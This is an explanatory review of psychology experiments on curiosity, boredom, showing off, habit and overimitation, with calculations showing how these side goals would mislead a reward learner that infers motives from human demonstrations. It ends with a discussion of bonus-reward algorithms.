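Hsee and Ruan's four experiments on curiosity in *The Pandora Effect* (2016) showed that people would expose themselves to things they disliked, including electric shocks, for no apparent benefit. The Association for Psychological Science's *Curiosity Leads Us to Seek Out Unpleasant, Even Painful, Outcomes* describes the first experiment. Students waiting for what they thought was the real experiment could pass the time by clicking pens supposedly left over from an earlier study. Half the students saw five pens with red stickers, which gave a shock, and five with green stickers, which did not. The others saw ten pens with yellow stickers and knew only that some of them gave a shock. Each group had 27 students, according to Scientific American's *Curiosity Is Not Intrinsically Good*.

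Participants who knew what each pen would do clicked about three, two red and one green, while those who did not know clicked about five.

The students were probably bored, but this design handles that well because both groups waited in the same way. Boredom can explain why people clicked pens at all, but not why one group clicked more. By this reasoning, about three of the five clicks would have happened without any uncertainty, and curiosity accounts for the other two.

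A literal learner could misread these clicks in several ways. It might treat each pen as a choice between clicking and leaving it alone. People clicked about 5 of 10 yellow pens, 2 of 5 red ones and 1 of 5 green ones, so the learner would value a click at 0 points for yellow, −0.41 for red and −1.39 for green. If it can attach rewards to colours, it will infer that yellow pens are the best to click. This reward fits the clicks perfectly, but a robot using it would still prefer yellow pens after someone had tested them all and labelled them with the results.

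If the learner can attach rewards only to outcomes, it may detect that something is wrong. About half the pens were live, so an untested pen should be worth roughly the average of a shock and no shock, or −0.90 points. That predicts about 3 clicks on 10 yellow pens instead of the observed 5. The missing 0.90 points is a rough estimate of what finding out was worth to the students. But the learner needs both groups for this comparison. If it sees only the yellow pens, it infers that a click is worth zero on average. If it also assumes that a harmless click is worth zero, it concludes that people don't mind shocks.

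To represent curiosity properly, the learner has to track what the demonstrator knows. A recording of someone clicking a pen does not include that information unless the experimenter adds it.

The other experiments make it less likely that the result was specific to the two groups or to shocks. In the second experiment, each student saw ten pens of each colour and again clicked more of the uncertain ones. In the third, students could press up to 48 buttons that played either running water or fingernails on a chalkboard. They pressed about 39 when most were unmarked and about 28 when most had labels. Those who pressed more felt worse afterwards, so they were probably not just enjoying the noise.

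In the fourth experiment, people could click on blurred pictures to reveal unpleasant insects, and they clicked less if they first had to predict how they would feel about it. Asking demonstrators a similar question beforehand might reduce detours made out of curiosity, though none of these experiments involved demonstrations.

People will also spend time to satisfy curiosity. In *Curiosity or savouring?*, participants waited longer to see the results of more uncertain lotteries, even though they could not use the information. They were curious about possible losses as well as possible gains. This is closer to the detour in the kitchen, where the person takes extra steps. A literal learner observing this would have to infer that waiting was pleasant, or that the result helped the participants in some way it had missed.

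### Shocks in an empty room

Boredom is harder to isolate. In the best-known experiment, Wilson et al. (2014) left people alone in a bare room for 15 minutes and asked them to entertain themselves with their thoughts. They could also press a button to give themselves an electric shock, which they had all felt beforehand. The main figures cover only the 42 people who had said they would pay to avoid feeling it again. Of these, 12 of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women pressed the button at least once, and one man pressed it 190 times.

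Wilson et al. conclude that many people found being alone with their thoughts so unpleasant that they preferred a shock. But everyone in the experiment was in the same empty room, and no comparison group had both the button and something interesting to do, so the experiment shows that people shocked themselves but doesn't establish their motive.

Two of their other studies bear more directly on the motive, though neither used shocks. In one, 15 people who spent the time reading, listening to music or browsing the web rated their enjoyment at an average of 6.87 on a nine-point scale, against 3.20 for 15 people who only thought. In the other, people did the thinking task at home, and 32% admitted cheating, for example by getting up or looking at their phones. If a learner had been given their behavior as demonstrations of "sit and think", some of those demonstrations would have included checking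 a phone.

*Is thinking really aversive?*, a commentary on the experiment, points out that most people (57%) never pressed the shock button and only 17% pressed it more than twice. Since a shock lasts a second or two, nearly everyone spent nearly all of the 15 minutes just thinking.

This disagreement matters for a literal learner because its estimate depends on how it divides up the time. If it treats each session as one decision, 18 of 42 people chose to be shocked, and the estimated value of the shock is −0.29 points, which makes it barely unpleasant. If it treats every second as a decision, a person who pressed once turned down the shock 899 times, and the estimate is −6.8 points. The second estimate is more consistent with what people had said they would pay, but it treats the one press as a slip, although the person may well have wanted to press the button.

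### Was it boredom or curiosity?

In *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, Eder, Maas and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in four versions with 254 people. They adjusted the shocks to each person, setting the standard one somewhat above the level they called slightly painful. In the first version, 70 people could choose a milder, standard, stronger or random shock. Of these, 62 gave themselves at least one shock, and most tried every kind.

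In the third version, Eder and colleagues added a button that did nothing, to test whether people only wanted a distraction from their thoughts. If so, they should have chosen the least unpleasant button, but they still pressed the ones that gave shocks. The median was 6.5 presses for the harmless button, 13.5 for the mild shock, 7.5 for the standard shock and 5.5 for the strong one. A literal learner would infer from these figures that a mild shock is more attractive than no shock, and that a strong shock is about as attractive as none.

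Eder and colleagues think that many people were curious about the shocks. In the two versions where they recorded timing, people first pressed a button after less than a minute on average, and they pressed most often in the first few minutes. This supports curiosity over boredom, which should have led to more presses as the wait went on. Accumulating pain could explain why people stopped giving themselves shocks, but not why presses of the harmless button also declined. The decline is also some evidence that curiosity fades, as assumed in the window calculation.

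The second version of Eder and colleagues' experiment also gives weaker evidence than it appears to. People tried every kind of shock before the wait began, which should have satisfied some of their curiosity. The share who then shocked themselves fell from 89% to 80%, which the paper reports as statistically significant (p = 0.026). That p-value seems to treat the 89% as a known constant instead of an estimate from 70 people. An ordinary comparison of the two groups gives a p-value of about 0.08, even for a one-sided test. The median number of shocks also rose from 10 to 22, which is hard to explain if people had less to be curious about.

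In the last version, people got help thinking of pleasant things, help thinking of unpleasant things, or no help. About 59% gave themselves shocks, with no significant difference between the groups. This counts against the idea that they did so to escape unpleasant thoughts. It is weaker evidence about boredom, because the groups' boredom ratings did not differ significantly either.

### Making people bored on purpose

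A better test of boredom changes how boring the situation is and keeps everything else the same. In *Eating and inflicting pain out of boredom*, 30 people spent an hour watching a documentary and another hour watching a single clip from it over and over. During the repeated clip, they ate more chocolate in one experiment and gave themselves shocks more readily in another. The same people had the same options in both sessions, so the difference is unlikely to reflect what they generally like.

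A learner that saw only the boring session would overestimate the appeal of both chocolate and shocks. Boredom seems to add value to whatever breaks the monotony, so the error in the estimated reward depends on what is within reach. In the kitchen, the learner might assign reward to the window because it is the only thing to look at on the way to the table.

PsyPost describes an experiment by Chantal Nederkoorn and colleagues in which 69 students watched one of three kinds of film for an hour. The sad film made people feel as bad as the boring one, but only the boring film increased the number of shocks, so a bad mood alone did not explain the increase. PsyPost also describes a later experiment in which bored people chose unpleasant sounds even when they had a pleasant alternative.

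These effects are not always robust. In another experiment with a repeated clip and 146 people, boredom increased the number of shocks only among those who had ever deliberately hurt themselves, and only after the researchers had dealt with three extreme values. Pollinger (2024) found that 30 minutes in a room with nothing to do did not increase boredom, which is a problem for any experiment that relies on an empty room to produce it.

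Together, the repeated-clip experiments support boredom as a motive, but the shocks in the empty room show little about it. A designer with a long series of demonstrations can't assume that the later ones are free of side goals, because boredom may have replaced curiosity by then.

### In front of friends

Gardner and Steinberg (2005) had people play a driving game either alone or with peers present. They took more risks when peers were there, and the effect was stronger in adolescents and young adults than in older adults.

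Suppose that driving on through a changing traffic light gains 1 point but has a 10% chance of causing a crash. If people drive on 27% of the time when they are alone, a literal learner infers that a crash loses 20 points. If they drive on half the time when friends are watching, it infers a loss of 10. These numbers are invented to show the direction of the error. A learner trained on drives with an audience would underestimate how much the driver minds crashing, and a car that used this reward would take the same risks even when empty.

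Drivers may take more risks around friends because they want to impress them, but friends can also distract a driver, make the game more exciting or encourage the driver to go on. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. A test for showing off could keep the friends in the room and vary whether they can see the screen. If drivers take more risks when their friends can see it, distraction and general excitement become less likely explanations. The reason may not matter much to a learner that only needs to discount the extra risk, because it can compare drives with and without friends. It does matter if the learner has to predict which other audiences will have the same effect.

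Behaviour that takes extra effort can also occur without an audience. In Chu and Schulz's sticker room, the children walked the spiral while the experimenter and the parent were outside.

### Old routes and new shortcuts

Out of habit, people may keep to a route they have learned even after a shorter one opens. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) cites a virtual-maze experiment as evidence. According to the paper, after nine repetitions of a maze, most people overlooked half of the shortcuts that became available.

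The original report of that experiment gives no such figure. The 128 participants watched a one-minute video tour of a maze nine times and then had to find their way to particular objects. A shortcut was available on at least half of the trials. Some people took no shortcuts, others took all of them, and many were in between.

The experiment also probably didn't measure habit. The participants had watched the route but never steered along it, so they had little chance to get used to making the turns. Everyone saw the tour the same number of times, so the results don't show whether repetition made any difference. People who were better at imagining a scene from another viewpoint took more shortcuts, which suggests that some of the others didn't know where the shortcuts led. The Hegarty Lab, which has developed its own version of the task, describes it as a measure of people's preference for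 shortcuts or familiar routes. But taking the familiar route doesn't show a preference if the person didn't know about the shortcut.

In a smaller group of 20 people, brain activity during the tour gave some support to the habit explanation. Those with more activity in a region associated with habitual responses, relative to one associated with mental maps, later took fewer shortcuts. The correlation was moderate (0.44) and only just reached statistical significance.

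Experiments with an older kind of maze strengthen the suspicion that people often miss shortcuts because they lack the knowledge to find them. In the "sunburst" maze, which the psychologist Edward Tolman and colleagues introduced in the 1940s, a rat learns a roundabout route to food. The experimenters then block that route and open several new paths, one of which leads straight to the food. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* reviews 47 such experiments and finds that subjects chose the shortcut more often than chance in only 17% of them. In *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension* (Wilson and Wilson, 2018), people in a virtual version of the maze did not pick the most direct corridor when there was no landmark near the goal.

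The old route was closed in these tests, so nobody could follow it out of habit, and the subjects still missed the shortcut. Missing a shortcut is therefore poor evidence of habit even when the old route is open. (In 32% of the sunburst experiments, the subjects favoured a path right next to the one they had learned, which might be a trace of habit, or just a reasonable guess.)

A literal learner would make the same mistake whichever explanation is right. Suppose a shortcut saves four steps at 1 point each, and a person who knows both routes takes the old one half the time. The learner has to treat the routes as equally valuable, so it infers that something along the old route is worth 4 points. It would infer the same 4 points if the person didn't know about the shortcut.

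The clearest evidence of habit in these sources comes from an experiment by Adams, which Gershman and colleagues describe. Rats learned to press a lever for food. Adams then applied the usual test for habit by making the food less valuable to them, pairing it with illness away from the lever. When the lever came back, moderately trained rats left it alone, but extensively trained rats kept pressing. A literal learner that saw only the extensively trained rats would conclude that they still wanted the food.

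An equivalent test with people and routes would need to vary how often each person had walked the old route. It would also need to ensure that everyone knew about the shortcut, for instance by leading them through it once beforehand. If people with more practice then kept to the old route more often, ignorance of the shortcut would no longer explain the difference. They might still have grown fond of the old route. To rule that out, the experimenter would have to make it less pleasant, as Adams did with the food.

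## Experiments on how human observers recognise side goals

People often notice that someone is playing, sending a signal or acting out of habit, even without an explanation. A machine that could do the same would be less likely to add the side goal to the task reward. In experiments, people treat wasted effort as a clue to another motive and infer that motive from the circumstances. But they also make some of the same mistakes as a literal learner.

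### Working backwards from an efficient plan

Observers start by assuming that people pursue their goals by the most efficient means they know of. Psychologists call this assumption the principle of rational action, and even infants seem to make it. If someone takes a longer route than necessary, an observer therefore has some reason to think the person wanted something besides reaching the destination.

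*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) turned this principle into a calculation called inverse planning, which combines the Boltzmann model with Bayes' rule. The observer therefore reasons much as a literal learner does, but can also consider more complicated goals.

Their example is a woman who walks down the street, pauses, turns and runs the other way. An observer who assumes she has one fixed goal can only conclude that she moves erratically. An observer who allows for changing goals can infer that she may have changed her mind, and one who allows for subgoals can infer that she may have stopped to post a letter before hurrying on. The tea carrier's trip to the window has the same three possible explanations, and only a subgoal would give the person a reason to go there again tomorrow. Even if the observer infers a subgoal, the model doesn't determine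 whether it is part of the task.

A rough calculation shows that an observer should need much less evidence to infer a subgoal they already have in mind. Suppose a grid has 150 squares, and the observer thinks there is a 10% chance that the walker has to stop somewhere on the way, with every square equally likely. A stop at one particular square then has a prior probability of 1 in 1,500, compared with 90% for no stop. If each step carries a 1-point penalty and β = 1, every wasted step makes a stop at the far end of the detour about 2.7 times as likely, relative to an error. The stop becomes the better explanation after eight wasted steps. If the observer already suspects one square, such as the one by the window, and gives it the whole 10%, three wasted steps are enough.

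In an experiment by Baker and colleagues, 16 people watched dots move through mazes towards one of three marked goals. The film paused at various points, and people rated how likely each goal was. The model in which goals can change matched their ratings best. People also took account of routes the dot had not taken. If it went round a wall with a gap in it, they thought it less likely to be heading for the goal that the gap led to. The same movement round a solid wall did not have this effect.

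Participants in the experiment learned from the instructions that each dot was an alien heading for a goal, and they could see every goal, so they had little reason to think of curiosity or play. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people generally explain detours as changes of mind.

### Recognising play

Chu and Schulz tested whether children use wasted effort to recognise play. They told 24 children, aged three to six, three stories about two characters with the same errand. One character would "just do what they're supposed to do" and the other would play, and the children had to say which one was playing. In the first story, one character picked up firewood from the ground while the other jumped for sticks in a tree. In the second, one ran straight to a box to fetch a key and the other hopped in a circle. For the third, the children saw a picture of two lift panels, one with a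 single lit button and the other with 15.

Fourteen children chose the inefficient character all three times, whereas about three would have done so if they had all been guessing. Nine chose it twice, and one never chose it. Inefficiency is a sensible clue, since children of about this age also took harder routes when they played.

However, the task was easier because participants were told that exactly one character was playing. Suppose children hop in a circle on 20% of playful trips and 2% of ordinary errands (invented numbers). If one of two children is playing, and one hops while the other runs straight, the odds are about 12 to 1 that the hopper is playing. But if only one trip in 20 is playful, there is only about a one in three chance that a lone child who hops is playing. The experiment is evidence that children associate inefficiency with play, but not that they would suspect play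 without being prompted.

Chu and Schulz add that the children might have picked the same character if asked who was being naughty or silly. The inefficient actions were also more eye-catching, and the experimenter knew which answer the researchers expected.

### Movements that look like messages

Waving, nodding and winking don't change the physical world. In *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*, Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022) propose that people recognise such movements as communication because they are rare, meaning that someone with a physical goal would hardly ever make them. A movement can be inefficient without being rare. People with a physical goal do zigzag towards objects, for example, but they seldom give a thumbs-up. Repeating a movement without changing anything also makes it rare.

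In the first studies, people watched a moving dot that represented someone walking, and judged whether the walker was trying to communicate with an observer overhead. The further the path departed from the shortest one, the more communicative they thought it was (correlation 0.80). Repetitions also raised the ratings. But when barriers explained the same paths, the average rating fell from 4.64 to 2.99 out of 7. Other people, who saw the paths in a setting where communication was unlikely, easily thought of other explanations. The shape of a path is therefore not enough to identify a message.

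Royka and colleagues also filmed a woman making hand movements, such as wiping her hands or moving her hair. In some versions she made the movement in a place where it could serve no purpose and repeated it three times. American viewers had to say whether anyone else was in the room. They inferred a second person on 95% of the trials with these versions, and said she was alone on 75% of the trials with ordinary versions. Among the Tsimane', a farming and foraging people in Bolivia, the figures were 79% and 68%.

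When viewers had to choose which of two movements was communicative, the Tsimane' chose the misplaced movement over the ordinary one on only 56 to 58% of trials, compared with 84% for Americans. Royka and colleagues caution that the groups may have understood the task differently.

A learner could use a similar test to look for teaching. The loops in the tile game would probably count as rare, because a person who steps back and forth over the same boundary ends up where they started. People may notice such signals without help, which could explain why telling adult observers that a demonstration was communicative improved their judgements so little. But the test would miss the curious tea carrier, since walking to a window has an obvious physical goal. Royka and colleagues also note that they treated physical and communicative goals as alternatives, whereas someone who teaches by demonstration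 usually has both.

### When the movement itself becomes the goal

If a movement achieves nothing and no one is there to receive a message, people may decide that the person just wanted to move that way. Schachner and Carey (2013), in *Reasoning about ‘irrational’ actions*, showed 128 adults an animated character, Tim, who jumped, slid left, jumped, slid right, and so on. For 26 of them, the scene included coloured balls and boxes, so Tim seemed to be sorting the balls, and all 26 said he intended to sort them. The other 102 saw the same movements in an empty space. Of these, 50 said he intended the movements themselves, while 33 gave him a goal beyond the movements, such as reaching for something overhead.

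These interpretations affected what people expected Tim to do next. Of those who thought the movements were the goal, 84% expected him to keep alternating between left and right. Among people who saw the same film but inferred an outside goal, 58% did, which is no better than chance.

In a second experiment, Tim was asleep while a machine pushed him through the movements. None of the 30 people who saw this said that the movements were his goal, compared with 14 of the 30 who saw him move by himself. People therefore see a pointless-looking movement as the goal only if they think the person meant to make it.

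Schachner and Carey explain why people should attribute a movement to an outside goal when there is one. Suppose a computer prints either random even numbers or random powers of two, up to 100, and it prints 16 and then 64. Both rules allow these numbers, but there are 50 even numbers and only seven powers of two, so the evidence favours powers of two by (50/7)², or about 51 to 1. "He wanted to move like that" is broad, like the even-number rule. It fits any movement, so it is a good explanation only when more specific ones fail.

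This explanation resembles one of the useless pairs in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, the one whose reward gives a point for whatever the person does. People usually avoid it because they start with a list of ordinary goals and expect others to pursue them efficiently. Armstrong and Mindermann would call these normative assumptions.

The experiment also suggests how a machine could infer a side goal that the demonstrator doesn't have. If a robot's camera failed to pick up the balls, the robot would be in the same position as the people who saw an empty space, and it might conclude that Tim likes jumping and sliding when he is only sorting balls.

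### Habit, and how readily people think of it

A habitual route can look exactly like a preferred one, so an observer has to know something about the person's past to tell them apart. Gershman and colleagues showed 264 adults a map on which an agent took the shortest open path between work and home, either twice or eight times. Then a shorter path opened. If people believe that habits grow with repetition, they should be less likely to predict the shortcut after eight trips than after two. The difference was in this direction but small, with 94% predicting the shortcut after two trips and 86% after eight.

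The researchers then revealed that the agent had kept to the old path and asked why. Of the people who had seen two trips, 43% mentioned habit, routine or something similar, as did 57% of those who had seen eight. Many people could therefore think of habit afterwards, although few had used it in their predictions.

In a follow-up, 51 people were reminded in the instructions that a commuter named Bob might have formed a habit. They put the chance that he would miss the shortcut at about 30% after five days of commuting and about 50% after many more. For the 33 people who weren't reminded, the number of days had no significant effect on the estimates.

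Gershman and colleagues suspect that people attribute behaviour to habit less often than they should. That may be true, but nobody measured how often real commuters would miss such a shortcut, so there is no correct figure to compare people's predictions with. The virtual-maze experiment they cite doesn't supply one, because it probably didn't measure habit. Their results are better evidence that people have a theory of habit but often don't use it until someone reminds them.

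People thought of habit more readily in a story about a door knob. A man in a new job learns that his office door will jam if he turns the knob anticlockwise. People predicted which way he would turn it, on a scale from 0 (definitely anticlockwise) to 100 (definitely clockwise). The average was 83 when his knobs at home turned clockwise and 41 when they turned anticlockwise. In the second case, people leaned slightly towards expecting him to turn it the wrong way, though not significantly on a two-sided test.

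They also expected habit to have more influence when he was in a hurry or distracted, which is consistent with research on habits. With anticlockwise knobs at home, the average prediction was 33 if he acted at once and 64 if he hesitated first. Across both kinds of knobs at home, it was 54 when he had a lot on his mind and 67 when he was focused.

In another version, the man turned the knob the wrong way and trapped a colleague in the office for the day. People chose between three explanations, which correspond closely to random error, a side goal and a reward.

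| Explanation | Knobs at home turn clockwise | Knobs at home turn anticlockwise |
|---|---|---|
| It was an accident | 27 of 41 | 8 of 41 |
| He was used to turning knobs this way | 9 of 41 | 32 of 41 |
| He wanted to trap his colleague | 5 of 41 | 1 of 41 |

The man's action was the same in both columns, and only his history differed. Hardly anyone thought he wanted to trap his colleague, presumably because few people want to do that. A literal learner with the same prior could also avoid that conclusion by treating the action as an accident. But it would then predict that his next mistake is equally likely in either direction, while someone who knows about the knobs at home can predict which way he will turn the next knob.

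People blamed the man less when habit could explain his mistake (48 out of 100, compared with 69). They also blamed him less when he was distracted, but whether he had hurried made no difference. Gershman and colleagues suggest that once he had turned the knob the wrong way, people attributed the mistake to habit even if he had hesitated. People who thought the mistake was an accident blamed him more than those who thought it was habit, perhaps because an accident seems easier to prevent.

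### Copying steps that do nothing

Children sometimes act as if they had failed to separate the task from the rest of a demonstration. Horner and Whiten (2005) showed three- and four-year-olds how to get a reward out of a transparent puzzle box. The children could see that some of the demonstrator's actions did nothing to release the reward, but they copied them anyway, while chimpanzees left them out. Lyons and colleagues (2007) called this overimitation and found that children did it even under time pressure, according to Schleihauf and Hoehl (2021) in *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*. Adults copy pointless actions even more faithfully than preschoolers, according to *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans*.

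Whether copying the taps is the literal learner's mistake depends on why people do it. They may wrongly think that tapping the box helps to open it, which in a Markov decision process would be an error about the dynamics. They may think that tapping is the proper way to open such a box, which makes tapping part of the task reward. Or they may understand the task perfectly well and tap because they want to be like the demonstrator, in which case the copying serves a side goal of their own.

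Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014), in *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, provide evidence against causal confusion. They showed 94 children, aged five to eight, how to do simple tasks such as taking a toy out of a box. Each demonstration included a pointless step, such as tapping the lid twice. Although the experimenter told the children to be as quick as they could, 62% copied at least one of these steps. Afterwards, the children rated the pointless steps as sillier than the useful ones. They rated the pointless steps they had copied as slightly sillier than those they had left out, though the difference was only just significant (p = 0.05).

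A child who thinks a step is silly may still not be sure it is useless. Suppose an unnecessary tap on the lid loses 1 point and leaving out a necessary one loses 20. Tapping then makes sense if there is more than a 5% chance that it matters. This reasoning is close to the "copy first, refine later" theory, in which people copy everything at first because deliberate actions usually have a purpose, then drop the useless parts as they learn more. A robot could also tap the lid as a precaution without recording that anyone values tapping, so it would not carry a preference for tapping into the next task.

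Evidence also suggests that children want to please or resemble the demonstrator. In the experiment by Marsh and colleagues, children who saw a live demonstration copied an average of 2.9 of the five pointless steps, while those who saw a video copied 1.2. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* (Rizvanović, Király and Sebanz, 2025) describes an earlier study in which four- and five-year-olds saw one adult open a box efficiently and another open it inefficiently. The children were more likely to use the inefficient method if the adult who had demonstrated it was in the room.

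*Social Learning in the Real-World* reports high rates of overimitation in children and adults who didn't know they were in an experiment and had no interaction with the demonstrator, so a wish to please can't easily explain their overimitation.

Whether children copy a step also depends on how the demonstrator describes it. *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit Facilitates the Human Capacity* summarises work by Clegg and Legare, who compared "this is how we do it" with "this is how she always does it". Children who heard the first description were more likely to copy inefficient actions and to teach them to others. This supports the idea that children copy what they take to be a norm. The second description also suggests that the action is just one person's habit.

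No single explanation fits all of this evidence. Marsh and colleagues suggest that confusion about causes may matter more before age five, and that social motives may matter more later.

### A kind adult and an unkind one

Schleihauf and Hoehl tried to separate these explanations with an unpleasant demonstrator. Five- and six-year-olds first saw one adult tear up another's drawing and a third adult comfort the victim. Either the unkind adult or the kind one then showed them how to get a marble out of a transparent box, and included four pointless actions. After the children took a turn, the other adult got a marble out without the pointless actions, and the children tried again. A separate group of 28 children saw no demonstration.

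The table combines the 61 children who saw a demonstration, whichever adult came first.

| Pointless action | No demonstration | After seeing the action | After another adult left it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clapping | 0% | 16% | 11% |
| Tapping a rod on the palm | 0% | 38% | 15% |
| Pushing a lever on the box | 50% | 57% | 34% |
| Pressing a button on the box | 11% | 74% | 48% |

Children copied the unkind adult about as much as the kind one, with no significant difference. Schleihauf and Hoehl take this as evidence that children at first copy without thinking much about who is demonstrating. Children also copied actions on the box far more often than actions away from it, as earlier studies had found.

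The comparison group makes that second result less impressive. Half of the children who had seen no demonstration pushed the lever anyway, probably to find out what it did, so pushing it is poor evidence of copying. Children who saw a demonstration did the two actions on the box 35 percentage points more often than children who didn't, and the two other actions 27 points more often. Most of the original 39-point gap between the two kinds of action therefore comes from what children would have done without a demonstration.

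Schleihauf and Hoehl also argue that children preferred the kind adult's method once they knew both. Children kept doing the pointless actions significantly more often than the comparison group only if they had learned them from the kind adult. But the children who learned them from the kind adult didn't differ significantly from those who learned them from the unkind adult, so this is weak evidence of a preference.

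The last column is the most useful for a designer. Children did each pointless action less often after a second person had left it out. A reward learner could make the same comparison between demonstrators if at least one of them does not share the side goal.

Overimitation can make such comparisons misleading, because people pick up pointless steps from one another. Bas and Mascaro (2023), in *Infants are sensitive to the social signaling value of shared inefficient behaviors*, argue that even infants are sensitive to this. Two people may take the same short route because it is the best one, but they are unlikely to choose the same long route by coincidence. The researchers showed 15-month-olds an animated character who followed two others, one along a necessarily long path and one along an unnecessarily long path. The infants looked longer when the character approached the efficient leader,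 which suggests they expected it to prefer the inefficient one. When the character had only watched the others, the pattern reversed.

Suppose ten colleagues each carry tea past the window once. By the earlier calculation, a literal learner that treats the trips as independent would favour a window value of 4 points over 0 points by about 485 million to 1. If nine of the colleagues copied the first, the evidence is closer to that from one trip, which gives odds of 7 to 1.

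### An unusual choice, and the signs of teaching

Infants may imitate more selectively than overimitation suggests. In an experiment by Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002), 14-month-olds watched an adult switch on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. They copied this if her hands had been free, but not if her hands had been busy, which could explain why she used her head. The researchers called this rational imitation. An infant who reasons this way would assume that a person with free hands must have a reason to use her head.

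The result is disputed. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, changed how noticeable the surroundings were in the two situations and got the opposite pattern. They conclude that the infants were probably distracted by other things they saw, and that rationality did little to explain their behaviour. Evidence from adults better supports the idea that observers discount an action when circumstances explain it, since adults did so when Royka and colleagues added barriers.

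Csibra and Gergely proposed that copying also depends on whether the adult seems to be teaching. In their theory, natural pedagogy, infants take eye contact and the special tone that adults use with children as signs of teaching, and treat what follows as worth learning. *Imitation in Chinese Preschool Children* describes a version of the lamp experiment in which infants copied the forehead touch more often when the adult communicated with them. But the same article cites studies in which three- and five-year-olds copied adults who gave no such signs. Marsh and colleagues found that older children were less likely to copy a pointless step if the demonstrator had looked at them just before it.

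Laboratory experiments may hide the effect of these signs of teaching by showing them to every participant. Rizvanović and colleagues found that about half of 101 children copied a pointless action, whether one adult or two had demonstrated it. The researchers point out that experimenters usually make eye contact with the child and say they are about to show something new, which may be enough to suggest teaching.

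### What children conclude from a lesson

When children believe someone is teaching them, this can also change what they think about things they haven't been shown. Bonawitz and colleagues (2011) gave children a toy with several hidden functions. When a teacher demonstrated one function, the children played almost exclusively with it, according to *Teaching in hunter–gatherer infancy*. Children who had seen no demonstration were more likely to find the others. *Accessing the Inaccessible* contrasts the knowledgeable adult's lesson with another condition, in which an adult who didn't know the toy set off a function by accident.

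The children's conclusion is reasonable if the adult really is teaching. Suppose there is an even chance that the toy has a second function, and that a teacher who knew of one would show it 80% of the time. If the teacher shows only one function, the chance that there is a second falls to 1 in 6. An adult who finds one function by accident gives no information about a second, so the chance stays at about one half. The pedagogic learner makes the same inference when someone keeps to the pavement, and it is unjustified for the same reason if the person was not teaching.

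Believing that an adult is teaching can also make children copy more. Buchsbaum and colleagues (2011) had preschoolers watch an adult perform sequences of actions on a toy, some of which produced an effect. The children were more likely to copy a whole sequence, including actions that may not have been needed, if the adult seemed to be a knowledgeable teacher rather than someone trying out the toy. Both results make sense if children expect a good teacher to leave out nothing important and include nothing pointless.

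Instruction does not always make children less curious. In *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, preschoolers played with a toy that had four functions. Instruction led them to try fewer different things only if the adult also demonstrated the function being taught. When the adult gave instruction without a demonstration, the children explored that function in more depth and still tried the others.

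### What a designer can borrow from human observers

These experiments are a good reason to record the circumstances of a demonstration. People understood the man at the door because they knew about the knobs at home, and they judged the walking paths differently when they could see barriers. A recording of the tea carrier's movements doesn't show how often the person has walked that route, whether they are in a hurry or who else is in the room. A designer could log all of this, but would still have to build habit and the presence of an audience into the learner as possible explanations.

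Learning how each person usually moves may also help. Jara-Ettinger's *Beyond rationality* reports that people quickly learn someone's idiosyncratic movements and discount them when inferring that person's goal. A machine that does this should learn the idiosyncrasies from tasks other than the one it is interpreting. If every recording shows the person carrying tea, the machine will treat the care they take to keep the cup level as an idiosyncrasy and discount it, even though it is part of the task.

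A designer could ask demonstrators which steps are "how we do it" and which are their own way. This will work less well for habits, because people often don't notice them.

These experiments measure what people believe about a demonstrator, so they are not a good reason to treat human judgements as correct. Tim and the alien dots had no motives for anyone to be right or wrong about. A robot that learned to reproduce people's beliefs would also learn their reluctance to consider habit as an explanation. It would learn their disagreements too, as when people who watched the same film of Tim inferred different goals for him.

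Measuring observers' accuracy requires demonstrations whose motive the researchers have set. Chu and Schulz's recordings of children fetching things would be suitable, because the researchers know which children were helping and which were playing. In the sticker room, only children who were playing took a detour. An observer who answered "playing" after every detour and "helping" otherwise would be right about 31 of the 38 children, or 82%. The seven mistakes would be playing children who went straight to the stickers, so they would do little harm to a reward learner. In the pencil room, the same rule would be right about only 25 of 38, or 66%, and seven of the 13 mistakes would be helpers who had reached for a pencil on the wall.

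## Tests of algorithms that estimate the demonstrator's motives

People can often tell why someone made a detour because they know something about the circumstances and what people tend to want. An algorithm has to get that knowledge from its designer or from extra data. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers tried several ways of supplying it, mostly with simulated demonstrators. Some work from 2025 and 2026 requires less information in advance or gets it from language models.

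### A bonus on top of a known task

Hussenot, Dadashi and colleagues (2020), in *Show me the Way*, use the additive model, with a task reward plus a side reward called a bonus. The bonus is meant to cover curiosity, fun, style, safety and other motives. It depends on everything the demonstrator has done so far, so it can represent a person who loses interest in a view after seeing it. Hussenot and colleagues wanted to keep the side goal, so that an artificial agent that receives the bonus would explore a new environment the way the demonstrator did.

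The learner gets recordings of what the demonstrator saw and did, along with the task reward at every step. It then solves two ordinary prediction problems:

1. It trains a neural network to predict the demonstrator's next action from the history so far. The network gives each action a score and predicts the action with the highest one. Hussenot and colleagues interpret the score as Q(h, a), the total reward the demonstrator can expect from taking action a after history h.
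2. If the scores are values, the reward for one step is the value before it minus the discounted value after it. The learner subtracts the known task reward and trains a second network to predict the remainder, which is the bonus:

B(h, a) = Q(h, a) − γ Q(h′, a′) − R_task(s, a)

Here h′ is the history after the step, and a′ is the action with the highest score at that point. The recordings contain no evidence about actions the demonstrator didn't take, so the learner trains the second network to give those actions a low bonus set by the designer.

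The method assumes the task reward, which is what reward inference is meant to find. Suppose the tea carrier's behaviour implies that passing the window is worth 4 points in total. The method returns a bonus of 4 if the designer says the task gives 0 points for the window, and a bonus of 0 if the designer says it gives 4. As in the window calculation, both splits fit the behaviour equally well, so the learner cannot detect a mistake in the assumed task reward.

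A designer could still use the method indirectly by first having people carry an empty cup to the table, so that there is nothing to cool and the task reward is obvious. The learner would estimate the window's bonus from those trips and subtract it from the reward it infers from trips with tea. This would work only if the window were equally attractive on both kinds of trip, and Hussenot and colleagues did not try it.

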